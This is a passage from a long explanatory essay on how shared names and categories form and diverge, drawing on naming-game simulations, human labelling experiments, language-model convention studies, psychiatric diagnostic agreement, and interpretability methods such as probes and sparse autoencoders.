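| Learning while communicating | 0.3–0.55 | 3.8–6.1 |

Agents of all three kinds could distinguish the colours well. Those that learned alone developed different categories despite having identical "eyes", much as Garside's macaques shared no colour categories. Agents that learned came to share categories only if they communicated. Inheritance also produced agreement, without any language, because copies of a few successful agents took over the population. But inherited categories took about 20 generations to adjust to new colours, while a learner needed only a few dozen games.

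A shared system of words and categories can also outlast the agents that created it. Steels and Belpaeme regularly replaced one agent in a population of five with a newcomer that had neither. The newcomers learned from the others, and communication broke down only when the replacements came too quickly.

Steels and Belpaeme tested whether learners who live among the same coloured things need language to form similar colour categories. They took agents that had no language and showed them colours from photographs of natural scenes or cities. The agents' categories became more alike, but clear differences remained.

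Steels and Belpaeme's simulation shows that communication could align people's categories, but human learning may work differently. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objects that the simulation leaves out much of the variation in how people see colour. Vogt and Smith (2005), in *Learning colour words is slow*, point out that children take much longer than the simulated agents to learn which colours the words refer to. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, argues that colours are unlike most categories, and that language evolved because it let people acquire categories by instruction. The sheet for novice chick sexers is an example of such instruction, which the agents could not give because they could only utter single words and point.

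### How pairs of people create names

In *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs gave eight pairs of students 12 tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces. In each of six rounds, one student in each pair described the figures so that the other, sitting behind a screen, could put an identical set in the same order. The describers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about eight in the last. One describer began with a person ice-skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended with "the ice skater".

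Fatigue and general practice at describing things can't fully explain why people use fewer words when they describe the same thing repeatedly. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 151 pairs of partners took turns describing one of ten tangrams for the other to pick out. Five of the tangrams were the target once in each of five blocks, while the other five were the target only once in the whole experiment. Descriptions shortened much more for the repeated tangrams than for the others.

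Ji and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the partners' name for a figure was like "Fido", which names one dog and does not help us name the next. If "ice skater" is such a name, it should apply only to the figure the partners created it for. But if the partners have come to see the figures in a similar way, they should also describe *other* figures more alike. We could likewise ask whether two tanners who agree about cowhides will agree about their first goatskin.

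Before and after the game, each person described 20 tangrams that the partners never discussed. Each tangram in the game looked like two of these. After the game, partners' descriptions of the 20 tangrams were slightly more similar in meaning, by 0.03 on a computer measure that scores identical descriptions as 1.

Getting used to the task could also have caused the increase, so a better test is whether the increase was larger for tangrams that resembled the repeated ones. It probably was (94% probability), but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The Bayes factor of 15.5, which the researchers call strong evidence, is the same 94% probability expressed as odds, so it adds no further support. The experiment makes it likely that such names extend to new cases, but it is less clear how much of this comes from using the same name repeatedly.

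Ji and colleagues also found that the more a tangram looked like one from the game, the more similarly a person described the two. This is weaker evidence, because people would probably describe similar figures in similar words even without ever having a partner.

Talking can also affect how people sort things. *Mind Melds*, by Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan, describes a 1998 experiment in which Arthur Markman and Valerie Makin asked pairs of people to build LEGO models. Those who talked while building later sorted the pieces more consistently than those who built the same models without talking. But Suffill's experiments suggest that people may not need to talk to each other for their sorting to align.

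### Why large groups choose similar names

*Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) found that large groups differed less from one another than pairs did, even though more people bring more ideas. The researchers created a series of 1,500 shapes that changed gradually from one to the next, with no natural boundaries. They divided 1,480 people into 80 pairs and 15 groups of each larger size (6, 8, 24 and 50 people).

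In every round, people met in random pairs within their group and saw three of the shapes. The speaker typed a label of up to six characters for one shape, and the hearer had to pick out that shape. Each earned 10 cents if the hearer was right and lost 1 cent otherwise. Everyone played at least 100 rounds and never saw the same shape twice, so they could only reuse a label by applying it to a new shape.

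The researchers compared the most successful labels in separate groups of the same size. They divided the number of labels that two groups had in common by the number that appeared in either. For example, two groups with four labels each, three of them shared, would overlap by 3/5, or 60%. The average overlap was 6% for pairs, 35% for groups of 24 and 50% for groups of 50. The pairs also differed greatly from one another in how they divided the series of shapes. The groups of 50 did not differ significantly from one another, although with only 15 groups, the test could have missed some differences.

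Guilbeault and colleagues explain this by how often people come up with each label on their own. Participants produced nearly 5,000 labels. A few, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people, but most occurred to very few. Suppose 2% of people would call a certain shape "sumo", and a label needs the support of a quarter of the group to spread. In a pair, one person is enough, and the chance that at least one of the two will think of it is 4%. In a group of 50, 13 people would have to think of it independently, which almost never happens. Because there are thousands of rare labels, a pair will often end up with one of them, but a large group will usually choose a common one.

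To test whether "crab" spread because it described the shapes better, the researchers ran six more groups of 24 in which 37% of the members were confederates trained to use "sumo" for the shapes that people usually called "crab". "Sumo" won in all six groups. "Crab" had also often failed to catch on when someone suggested it in a pair. A label's success therefore depends on how many people use it as well as how well it fits.

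Different starting points may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Steels and Belpaeme, whose separate populations developed different categories. Their agents started with no words or categories, while Guilbeault's participants all lived in the United States and had English as their first language. Many of these participants thought of the same animal when they saw a new shape. The experiment shows how a large group can bring out tendencies its members already share, but not that groups with different languages and cultures would settle on the same categories.

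### How a minority can change a name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested whether a minority could overturn a name that a group had already adopted. They divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began using a different one and kept using it. They overturned the established name in every group where they made up at least 25% of the members, and in none where they made up less.

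People may switch to a new name before more than half of the others have, despite what the tannery example might suggest, because they don't know what everyone else is doing. Suppose that everyone remembers their last five partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 25% of a large group always use the new name, about 10% of the other members will have heard it from at least three of their last five partners, and they will switch. The new name then makes up 33% of what people hear, which leads 20% of the others to use it, and its share soon passes half. If only 15% always use it, fewer than 3% of the others switch at first, and the new name never spreads to more than about 6% of them.

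The 25% threshold may not hold elsewhere. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, cite theoretical models that put it between 10% and 40%, and studies outside the laboratory in which as few as 0.3% of people brought about a change in language or society. Apart from the money, people in Centola's experiment had little reason to care what they called the face. They might give up a name less easily if it mattered to them.

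### Conventions among language models

Ashery and colleagues also ran a naming game with groups of 24 language-model agents. Each group consisted of copies of one of four models from 2023 and 2024. In each round, two agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent received a record of its own last five rounds, but the instructions did not mention a group, and the agents received no reward for wider agreement.

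The groups still settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. However, some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no significant preference for them at the start.

To find out why, the researchers gave agents only two choices, Q and M. Copies of Llama 3.1 with no previous games chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half. By the third game, they chose M 56.3% of the time. The increase came from how they reacted to failure. An agent that failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many games, this gave M a growing advantage.

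The agents in Ashery and colleagues' experiment had a bias in how they responded to their past games, so it could not show up in their first choice. The experiment therefore does not support their conclusion that a group can develop a bias when its members have none. The result still matters in practice, because testing each agent only once would not have predicted which letter the group would choose.

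The same bias affected how easily a minority could change a convention. Overturning one took from 2% to 67% of the agents, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started with the weaker letter abandoned it even without any committed agents, whereas in the simplest naming game a group that agrees never changes its word.

Names can also change as one learner passes them on to the next. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias toward efficient compression*, studied this with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. They first assigned made-up words to colours at random. A model saw a small sample of these pairs and then named all 330 colours in a standard chart. The researchers gave a sample of its answers to the next copy, and so on. The models never communicated about a colour or received points for being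 understood.

Imel and Zaslavsky measured how efficient each set of names was. Having more words lets a speaker identify a colour more accurately, but it also makes the system more complex. An efficient system minimises

complexity − β × accuracy,

where β is the importance of accuracy. Over the generations, the names became more efficient and more like those of the 110 languages in the World Color Survey. An earlier experiment with people had found a similar trend. Gemini produced systems as complex as human ones, while Llama's stayed simpler.

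The researchers take this as evidence that the models have a general tendency towards efficient categories and were not just imitating their training data. The made-up words did prevent the models from repeating English names. But the models had learned from human writing about colours, which could have influenced how they grouped them. Separating the two explanations would require a model that had never learned human colour words.

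### Naming sexual harassment

In all the games described so far, both players gain when they understand each other. In real life, people may need a name for something that others would prefer not to recognise. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University for eight years. A professor there repeatedly touched her against her will, and she began using the stairs so that he could not corner her in the lift. The stress made her ill. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefits and had to say why she had left, she said her reasons were personal, and the authorities rejected her claim.

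In 1975, Wood and other women met at Cornell and discovered that they had all had similar experiences. They planned a public meeting and needed a name for these experiences to put on the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but wanted a name that would cover both subtle and obvious behaviour. Someone suggested "sexual harassment", and they all agreed at once.

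Fricker calls what happened to Wood a *hermeneutical injustice*. Women had too little influence on the concepts society used to understand itself, so there was no concept for what Wood had gone through. The professor lacked the concept too, but this did not harm him. In Fricker's view, the lack of a concept kept Wood from fully understanding her own experience and from explaining it to others.

Rebecca Mason (2011), in *Two Kinds of Unknowing*, replies that people can understand their experience even if the wider society has no concept for it. José Medina has argued that Fricker pays too little attention to how people make sense of such experiences before an established term exists. Much of the story supports these critics. Wood knew enough to avoid the lift. The women recognised that their experiences were alike before they had a name for them, and they could tell that the first three names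 were not quite right. They could also describe what had happened to them, so their concept was already partly explicit. They still lacked a short label that strangers would understand.

Still, Wood seems to have learned only by talking to the others that her experience was an example of something common. Her answer on the benefits claim is harder to interpret. She may not have known how to describe what had happened, or she may have known but expected the official not to listen. Fricker later acknowledged that a group can understand its experience well and still be unable to make outsiders understand it.

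Gaile Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, argues that powerful people sometimes refuse to learn concepts that others have developed. Lewis's game doesn't allow for this, because the cutter always gains by learning the grader's code. But an employer who might have to pay compensation for sexual harassment may be better off not learning what the term means.

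## Does sharing a word mean sharing a concept?

Once the women at Cornell had settled on "sexual harassment", strangers could use the term too. But a stranger might apply it to different behaviour, and so have a different category. Or they might apply it to the same behaviour but have different beliefs about it, which would give them a different conception of the same category. Some experiments suggest that even meaningless words make people's categories more alike, while others have found a lot of disagreement about what ordinary nouns mean.

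### Measuring how similarly people arrange things

In *Mind Melds*, Suffill and colleagues tested whether hearing the same words makes people arrange things in more similar ways. They drew two irregular shapes and distorted each one many times to make two families of shapes that were easy to tell apart but hard to name. In the first experiment, 129 students dragged 20 shapes on a screen to put similar ones close together.

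Two of the three groups first did a matching task, in which they saw one shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. One of these groups heard "a talp" or "a gek" with each shape, depending on the shape's family, and the other heard white noise. The third group went straight to arranging the shapes. Nobody had to learn or use the words.

The researchers then measured *representational alignment*, which is how similarly people arrange the same items. Two people may use different corners of the screen, so the measure uses only the distances between shapes. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each arrange two talps (T1 and T2) and two geks (G1 and G2) in a row. The table gives the distance between each pair in centimetres, with ranks from nearest to farthest in brackets.

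| Pair | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 6 (4) |
| G1 and G2 | 2 (2) | 3 (2) | 7 (5) |
| T2 and G1 | 7 (3) | 8 (5) | 5 (3) |
| T1 and G1 | 8 (4) | 10 (6) | 1 (1) |
| T2 and G2 | 9 (5) | 5 (3) | 2 (2) |
| T1 and G2 | 10 (6) | 7 (4) | 8 (6) |

Ann and Ben both keep the talps apart from the geks, while Cat puts each talp next to a gek. If *d* is the difference between two people's ranks for a pair, and there are *n* pairs, their alignment is

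1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1).

This is 1 if the ranks are identical and −1 if they are reversed. For Ann and Ben, the squared differences add up to 16, so their alignment is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. For Ann and Cat they add up to 36, which gives −0.03.

Twenty shapes give 190 distances between pairs. Suffill and colleagues compared each person with everyone else in the same group and averaged the scores. They ran a second experiment online with 122 people, using dots arranged roughly in a circle or a square. The average alignments were as follows.

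| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Matching task with labels | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Matching task with noise | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| No matching task | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Labels increased alignment in both experiments, but the scores are low. Two people whose arrangements separated the families perfectly but had nothing else in common would score about 0.75.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the averages. Each person belongs to many pairs, so one person's unusual arrangement lowers many scores. When the researchers allowed for this more strictly, the advantage of labels over noise was not statistically significant in either experiment alone, but it was when they combined the two.

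### Why labels increased alignment

Labels seem to do more than show people how many groups to make. In the first experiment, people who had heard labels made fewer clusters, 3.1 on average compared with 4.1 after noise, but the effect of labels on alignment stayed the same when the researchers controlled for the number of clusters.

How *categorical* the arrangements were mattered much more. The researchers measured this as

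log(average distance between families / average distance within families).

In the first experiment, the average was 0.65 with labels and 0.40 with noise, and controlling for this average removed the effect of labels on alignment. In the second, controlling for it left only a small effect, but the explanation is less secure because the averages were 0.66 and 0.60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

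This fits the label-feedback hypothesis, which holds that a word makes things seem more typical of their kind. But people could already see the two families, and even those who skipped the matching task tended to keep them apart. The words seem to have made people rely more on a division they would have noticed anyway. It is unclear whether nonsense words would also help people agree on a division that is hard to see.

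In the first experiment, labels also made people agree *less* about the distances between shapes of the same family. Perhaps someone who had decided that a shape was a talp paid little attention to where it belonged among the other talps. Labels did not reduce this agreement in the second experiment.

### Does it have to be the same word?

Having names for categories might make people agree more on how to sort things, even if each person's names are different. Suffill, Branigan and Pickering (2019), in *Novel Labels Increase Category Coherence*, tested this by asking 400 people to sort photographs of mountains into two boxes. For half of them, the boxes had nonsense names such as "rah" and "jib". The names varied enough that the researchers never had to compare two people with the same ones.

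In one experiment, people had to sort the mountains in a way that made sense to themselves. In the other, the sorting also had to make sense to another person, and people expected the researchers to compare it with a partner's. The table shows the average agreement within each group, where 1 is complete agreement.

| Goal | Boxes without names | Boxes with names |
|---|---|---|
| Make sense to oneself | 0.29 | 0.28 |
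| Make sense to another person too | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The difference in the second row is significant, and the researchers conclude that new names help only when people aim to coordinate. But people with both names and a partner in mind agreed no more than people with neither. Part of the difference comes from people without names, who agreed slightly less when they were trying to make sense to someone else.

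Labels helped in *Mind Melds* even though nobody had asked people to coordinate. One likely reason is that people heard each word with many examples, so they could learn what it applied to. The people sorting mountains had only a name on a box and had to decide for themselves whether it meant tall mountains, sharp ones or snowy ones. Having a goal to coordinate may matter more when the word comes without examples.

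It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit of conversation comes from names. In Markman and Makin's LEGO experiment, the partners who talked while building worked out names for the pieces, but they also worked together and responded to each other. Suffill and colleagues (2016) found that nonsense labels made people sort unfamiliar shapes more similarly, whether or not they had any exposure to a partner. However, *The role of labelling and interaction* (Suffill, 2019) reports that native speakers of English and Mandarin did not always sort more similarly after discussing their categories, even when they were trying to.

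People who share a language usually share many experiences too. *The role of shared labels and shared experiences in representational alignment*, by Mukherjee, Suresh and colleagues, therefore uses neural networks, whose experience can be controlled. The researchers first trained ten networks on ordinary photographs, then trained copies of each on pictures of spheres, cubes, cylinders and capsules. Some copies learned to name the shapes, some to match identical pictures, and some to do both. The share of these pictures that any two networks had in common ranged from all to none.

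Networks that shared more of their training pictures were more aligned, but the overlap mattered less if they had learned names. Even among networks trained on identical pictures, those that had learned names were more aligned than those that had only learned to match.

The names had a stronger role here than "talp" and "gek" did, because training adjusted the networks whenever they gave the wrong name. All the networks that learned names were therefore learning to meet the same standard, like children whose parents correct them rather than students who happen to hear a word. The simulation shows that learning names under correction can make up for differences in experience, but it doesn't show that just hearing the names would be enough.

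### Disagreement behind ordinary nouns

According to *Avoiding Conflict*, the philosopher Diego Marconi thought that speakers' knowledge of ordinary words such as "spoon" was close enough to count as identical. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for differences in how people understand ordinary words by asking 1,799 people about common animals and American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one of the two topics, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. They answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

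The researchers then estimated how many different patterns of answers there were for each word. Putting everyone in one group would fit the answers poorly, while giving each person their own group would fit them perfectly but be uninformative. Their statistical model balances these extremes. Before taking the answers into account, it gives the *n*th person a probability of *x*/*n* of joining an existing group of *x* people and a probability of 1/*n* of starting a new one. This favours a few large groups, so the model adds a group only if the better fit outweighs that preference.

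With about 100 people per word, the model found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The probability that two people chosen at random belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the results showed similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

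Marti and colleagues describe the groups as having different concepts, but "different conceptions" seems more accurate. Two people may disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still call the same birds penguins. This is especially clear for the politicians, since people with very different views of Abraham Lincoln are still thinking about the same man. Philosophers such as Brandom, who tie concepts to inferences, could count more of these differences as differences in concepts. But they would need to know which inferences people draw about seals, and similarity judgements reveal little about that.

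The number of groups may also exaggerate how much people differ about each word. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, asked similar questions and found that some people gave more weight than others to whether two animals belong to the same biological group. The same people also gave more weight to shared kinds when they judged artefacts. A single habit like this could affect someone's answers about finches, penguins and whales, even if they understood each word in the usual way.

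Marti and colleagues also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others would agree with each of their answers. People typically guessed about two-thirds, whether the true figure was 80% or close to zero. Slips may explain many of the overestimates for the rarest answers, since someone who meant to choose "penguin" but pressed the key for "whale" would reasonably expect most people to agree with the intended answer. But people also overestimated agreement when, say, 30% or 40% of people gave the same answer, and slips are a less plausible explanation for those cases.

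### Clear cases and borderline cases

Some disagreement about words arises only at the edges of a category. In 1973, the linguist William Labov found that people disagree over which containers are cups and which are bowls, especially when the containers are unusual. They might have much the same idea of a cup and still disagree about a container halfway between a cup and a bowl.

In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tested whether people also disagree about clear cases. They asked 253 people to adjust cartoon faces, one feature at a time, to make them look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated how well the faces matched six emotion words. As expected, people disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces expressed something positive or negative. But their ratings of how *happy* a face looked varied more for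 the faces made to look happy than for the ambiguous ones.

The researchers standardised each person's ratings in case people used the rating scale differently. If this correction worked, people can understand "happy" differently even when the face is not a borderline case. However, ratings can also vary because people who agree that a face looks happy disagree about how happy it looks.

### Different names, similar sorting

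People can also use different words and still see things in much the same way. In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues showed 60 household containers to speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. Grouping the containers by their most common name gave seven categories in English, 15 in Spanish and five in Chinese. Yet the three groups of speakers produced very similar results when they sorted the containers by overall similarity.

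A lifetime of calling some containers "bottles" and others "jars" seems to have had little effect on which ones look alike, since speakers of the three languages sorted them similarly. But the containers were familiar, and people in all three countries use them in similar ways. Names may have more influence when people have little else to judge by, as with the talps and geks. Malt and colleagues also compared the average sorting of each language group, and averages can agree even if individuals within each group differ.

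Speakers can also describe a category that their language has no single word for. Rissman, Liu and Lupyan (2023), in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*, give the example of "seafood", which includes fish and shellfish. The closest Spanish word, *mariscos*, leaves out fish, but a Spanish speaker can say *mariscos o pescado*. Rissman and colleagues think such gaps still make communication harder. A Spanish speaker might have no trouble thinking of seafood as one category, but would need more words to tell someone else about it.

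### One manual, different diagnoses

Psychiatrists try to prevent disagreements about words by writing down definitions. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists criteria for each disorder. Before the fifth edition came out in 2013, Darrel Regier and colleagues tested draft criteria at hospitals in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient between four hours and two weeks apart, and neither knew the other's diagnosis.

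The percentage of patients on whom two clinicians agree can be misleading, because they will agree about many patients by chance, especially when a disorder is rare. Researchers therefore use a statistic called *kappa*:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the proportion of patients on whom the clinicians agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion we would expect by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

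Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 20. They both diagnose it in 10 patients and both rule it out in 70, so they agree on 80% of patients. By chance, they would both diagnose it in 4% of patients (0.2 × 0.2) and both rule it out in 64% (0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each had diagnosed depression in half the patients, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

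The trials produced very different results for different disorders.

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (including dementia) | 0.78 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (a proposed diagnosis) | 0.00 |

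Clinicians with the same manual agreed fairly well about dementia but poorly about depression, although depression is one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. One possible reason is that the definition of depression covers very different patients. The manual requires at least five of nine symptoms, including either low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. In all, 227 combinations of symptoms meet this requirement, and two people with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. Two clinicians could know the list by heart and still have different typical patients in mind.

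But agreement can be low even if the clinicians understand "depression" the same way. A patient may mention sleeping badly in one interview and not in the other, or may feel better a week later. To rule this out, researchers could show both clinicians a recording of the same interview. Any remaining disagreement would have to come from how they interpreted what the patient said or how they applied the criteria.

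### What a shared word settles and what it hides

People can share a rule for using a word without thinking alike about the things it covers. In 1893, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruits or vegetables, because the answer determined whether importers owed a tax. The court relied on the ordinary meaning of the words and chose "vegetable", although botanists classify tomatoes as fruit. After that, officials could classify tomatoes consistently and correct importers who disagreed, without having to change what anyone believed about tomatoes.

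People can correct each other most easily when they can look at the thing they disagree about. In Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words*, the researcher De Meyer observes that if someone calls a penguin black, another person can point to the bird and suggest that it is mostly white. This is harder with "fairness" or "freedom". Two people may agree that a policy should be fair and discover only when they have to divide money that one meant equal shares and the other meant shares in proportion to work.

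Agreeing on a word can also make people less likely to look for such differences. An article from the National Communication Association describes a woman called Elaine, who thought the host of the children's programme *Blue's Clues* was flirting with his audience when he told them how smart they were. She used "flirting" to mean playful, non-sexual banter, but another woman, Susan, used the word very differently. If they heard about an incident at work and agreed that it was "just flirting", they might not realise that one meant friendly teasing and the other a sexual advance.

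## Do trained networks contain unnamed concepts?

Researchers can record every number a trained neural network computes and change any of them to see what happens, which nobody can do with the steps of sorting in the tannery grader's head. This makes unnamed distinctions easier to look for in a network than in a person, but it is still hard to tell what counts as finding one.

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an *activation*. In one layer of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, every chess position produces 16,384 numbers. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A single number is often high for several unrelated kinds of input, so researchers mostly look for *features*, which are patterns across many numbers that correlate with a property of the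 input or output. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space, which is called the *linear representation hypothesis*.

### Reading a property and changing it

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from an activation **h**. It computes

**w**·**h** + *b* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. For example, if **h** is (2, −1, 3), **w** is (1, 2, 0.5) and *b* is −1, the result is 2 − 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe predicts that the property is present. Researchers choose **w** and *b* to fit examples they have labelled, then test the probe on new ones.

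If the probe does well, the property is *decodable* from the activation. But a probe for nouns might have memorised which words are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check called a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train a probe to predict it. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success with nouns is weak evidence that the network represents nouns as a category.

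Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is there, which by Dretske's definition is not enough for representation. To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change the activation and see what the network does. They can add a direction **v**, which they call *steering*, or remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction **w**:

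- steering: **h**′ = **h** + α**v**
- removal: **h**′ = **h** − (**w**·**h** / **w**·**w**) **w**

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering changes the probe's result by α(**w**·**v**), whatever the rest of the network does, so a change in that result is not evidence that the network uses what the probe reads. After removal, **w**·**h**′ is always 0 and the probe gives the same answer for every input. If the network still performs its task as well as before, it did not need what the probe was reading.

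### A probe for something the network does not need

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so after ([{ the only possible closing bracket is }. The *depth* is the number of open brackets, which is 3 at that point, but knowing it does not help to choose between }, ] and ).

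The networks were *transformers*, the design behind most language models. A transformer uses *attention* to bring in information from earlier positions, giving some more weight than others. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth. Yet when the researchers removed the directions the probe used, accuracy did not fall. When they instead blocked attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by about 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

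So depth could be decoded, but the network did not need the decoded directions to choose a bracket. Showing that the network never used depth is harder, because a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half the variation in depth, and the network may have stored more information about depth elsewhere. In further tests, Sharma and colleagues found that the probe's directions help determine where attention goes.

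A failed probe doesn't show that an activation is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the early layers, the activations for the objects themselves affected the answer, although a probe could not read the count from them well. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count fairly accurately from a part of the network that summarises the whole image, but replacing the activation there did not change the answer.

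### Looking for features without labels

A probe can find only properties that a researcher has already thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels, so it might find distinctions nobody has named. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe it with two equations:

**z** = σ(W₁**h** + **b**₁)

**ĥ** = W₂**z** + **b**₂

The first turns the activation **h** into a list **z** of feature strengths, and the function σ makes most of them zero. The second tries to rebuild the activation by adding up one direction for each active feature, in proportion to its strength. Training adjusts the numbers in both equations to minimise

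|**h** − **ĥ**|² + α × penalty(**z**).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The penalty is often the sum of the feature strengths, and α sets its weight. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the strongest few features. For one layer of the language model GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 features, of which only 64 could be active at once. The full set of directions is called a *dictionary*. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it and try to describe what those texts have in common.

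The penalty can favour a description that differs from the network's own. Suppose a network uses one direction for trees and another, at right angles to it, for pavements. Every text in the training data mentions both, activating these directions with strengths 3 and 4. A dictionary with separate features for trees and pavements has a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature for trees beside pavements can rebuild the same activations perfectly with a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so training would produce the single feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that no method of this kind can reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

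More varied texts make the single feature less useful. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone whose only word for a sidewalk or a tree is "sidewalktree". This person would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own, and would be better off with separate words for "sidewalk" and "tree".

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to examine what a probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It ranked features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly they appeared to affect the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that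 ranked highly only on the match to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe had found some features the model used and many it hardly used.

The table shows what each kind of result allows us to conclude.

| Result | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe works on new examples | The property is decodable | Whether the network uses it |
| Steering changes the output as expected | The network can respond to this direction | Whether it normally does |
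| Removal makes the network worse at a task | The network uses something along this direction | Whether researchers have described it correctly |
| Removal makes no difference | The task does not require this direction | Whether the same information is stored elsewhere |
| A few features rebuild each activation | The dictionary is a compact description | Whether another dictionary would do as well |

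### Many dictionaries for one network

If a network's features exist independently of the method used to find them, two dictionaries for the same activations should contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other and measured the cosine between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle.

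For the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the 131,000 features were shared. The figure was 42% for a smaller dictionary and a much smaller model, Pythia 160M. Many unshared features still had a clear interpretation. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model really uses.

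In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed that features can also have parts. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a first one's dictionary, and it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The feature could still be a concept, since people can also split "bachelor" into "unmarried" and "man". But the three parts also fit Max Planck, so a concept of Einstein must include something more.

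Later results suggest that the differences between dictionaries are not random. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 and, using a less demanding test for a match, found that about 52% of features were stable, appearing in nearly all the dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, appearing in almost none. The unstable features mattered less. Removing them had little effect on how well the dictionary rebuilt activations or GPT-2 predicted the next word, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation and word fragments, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

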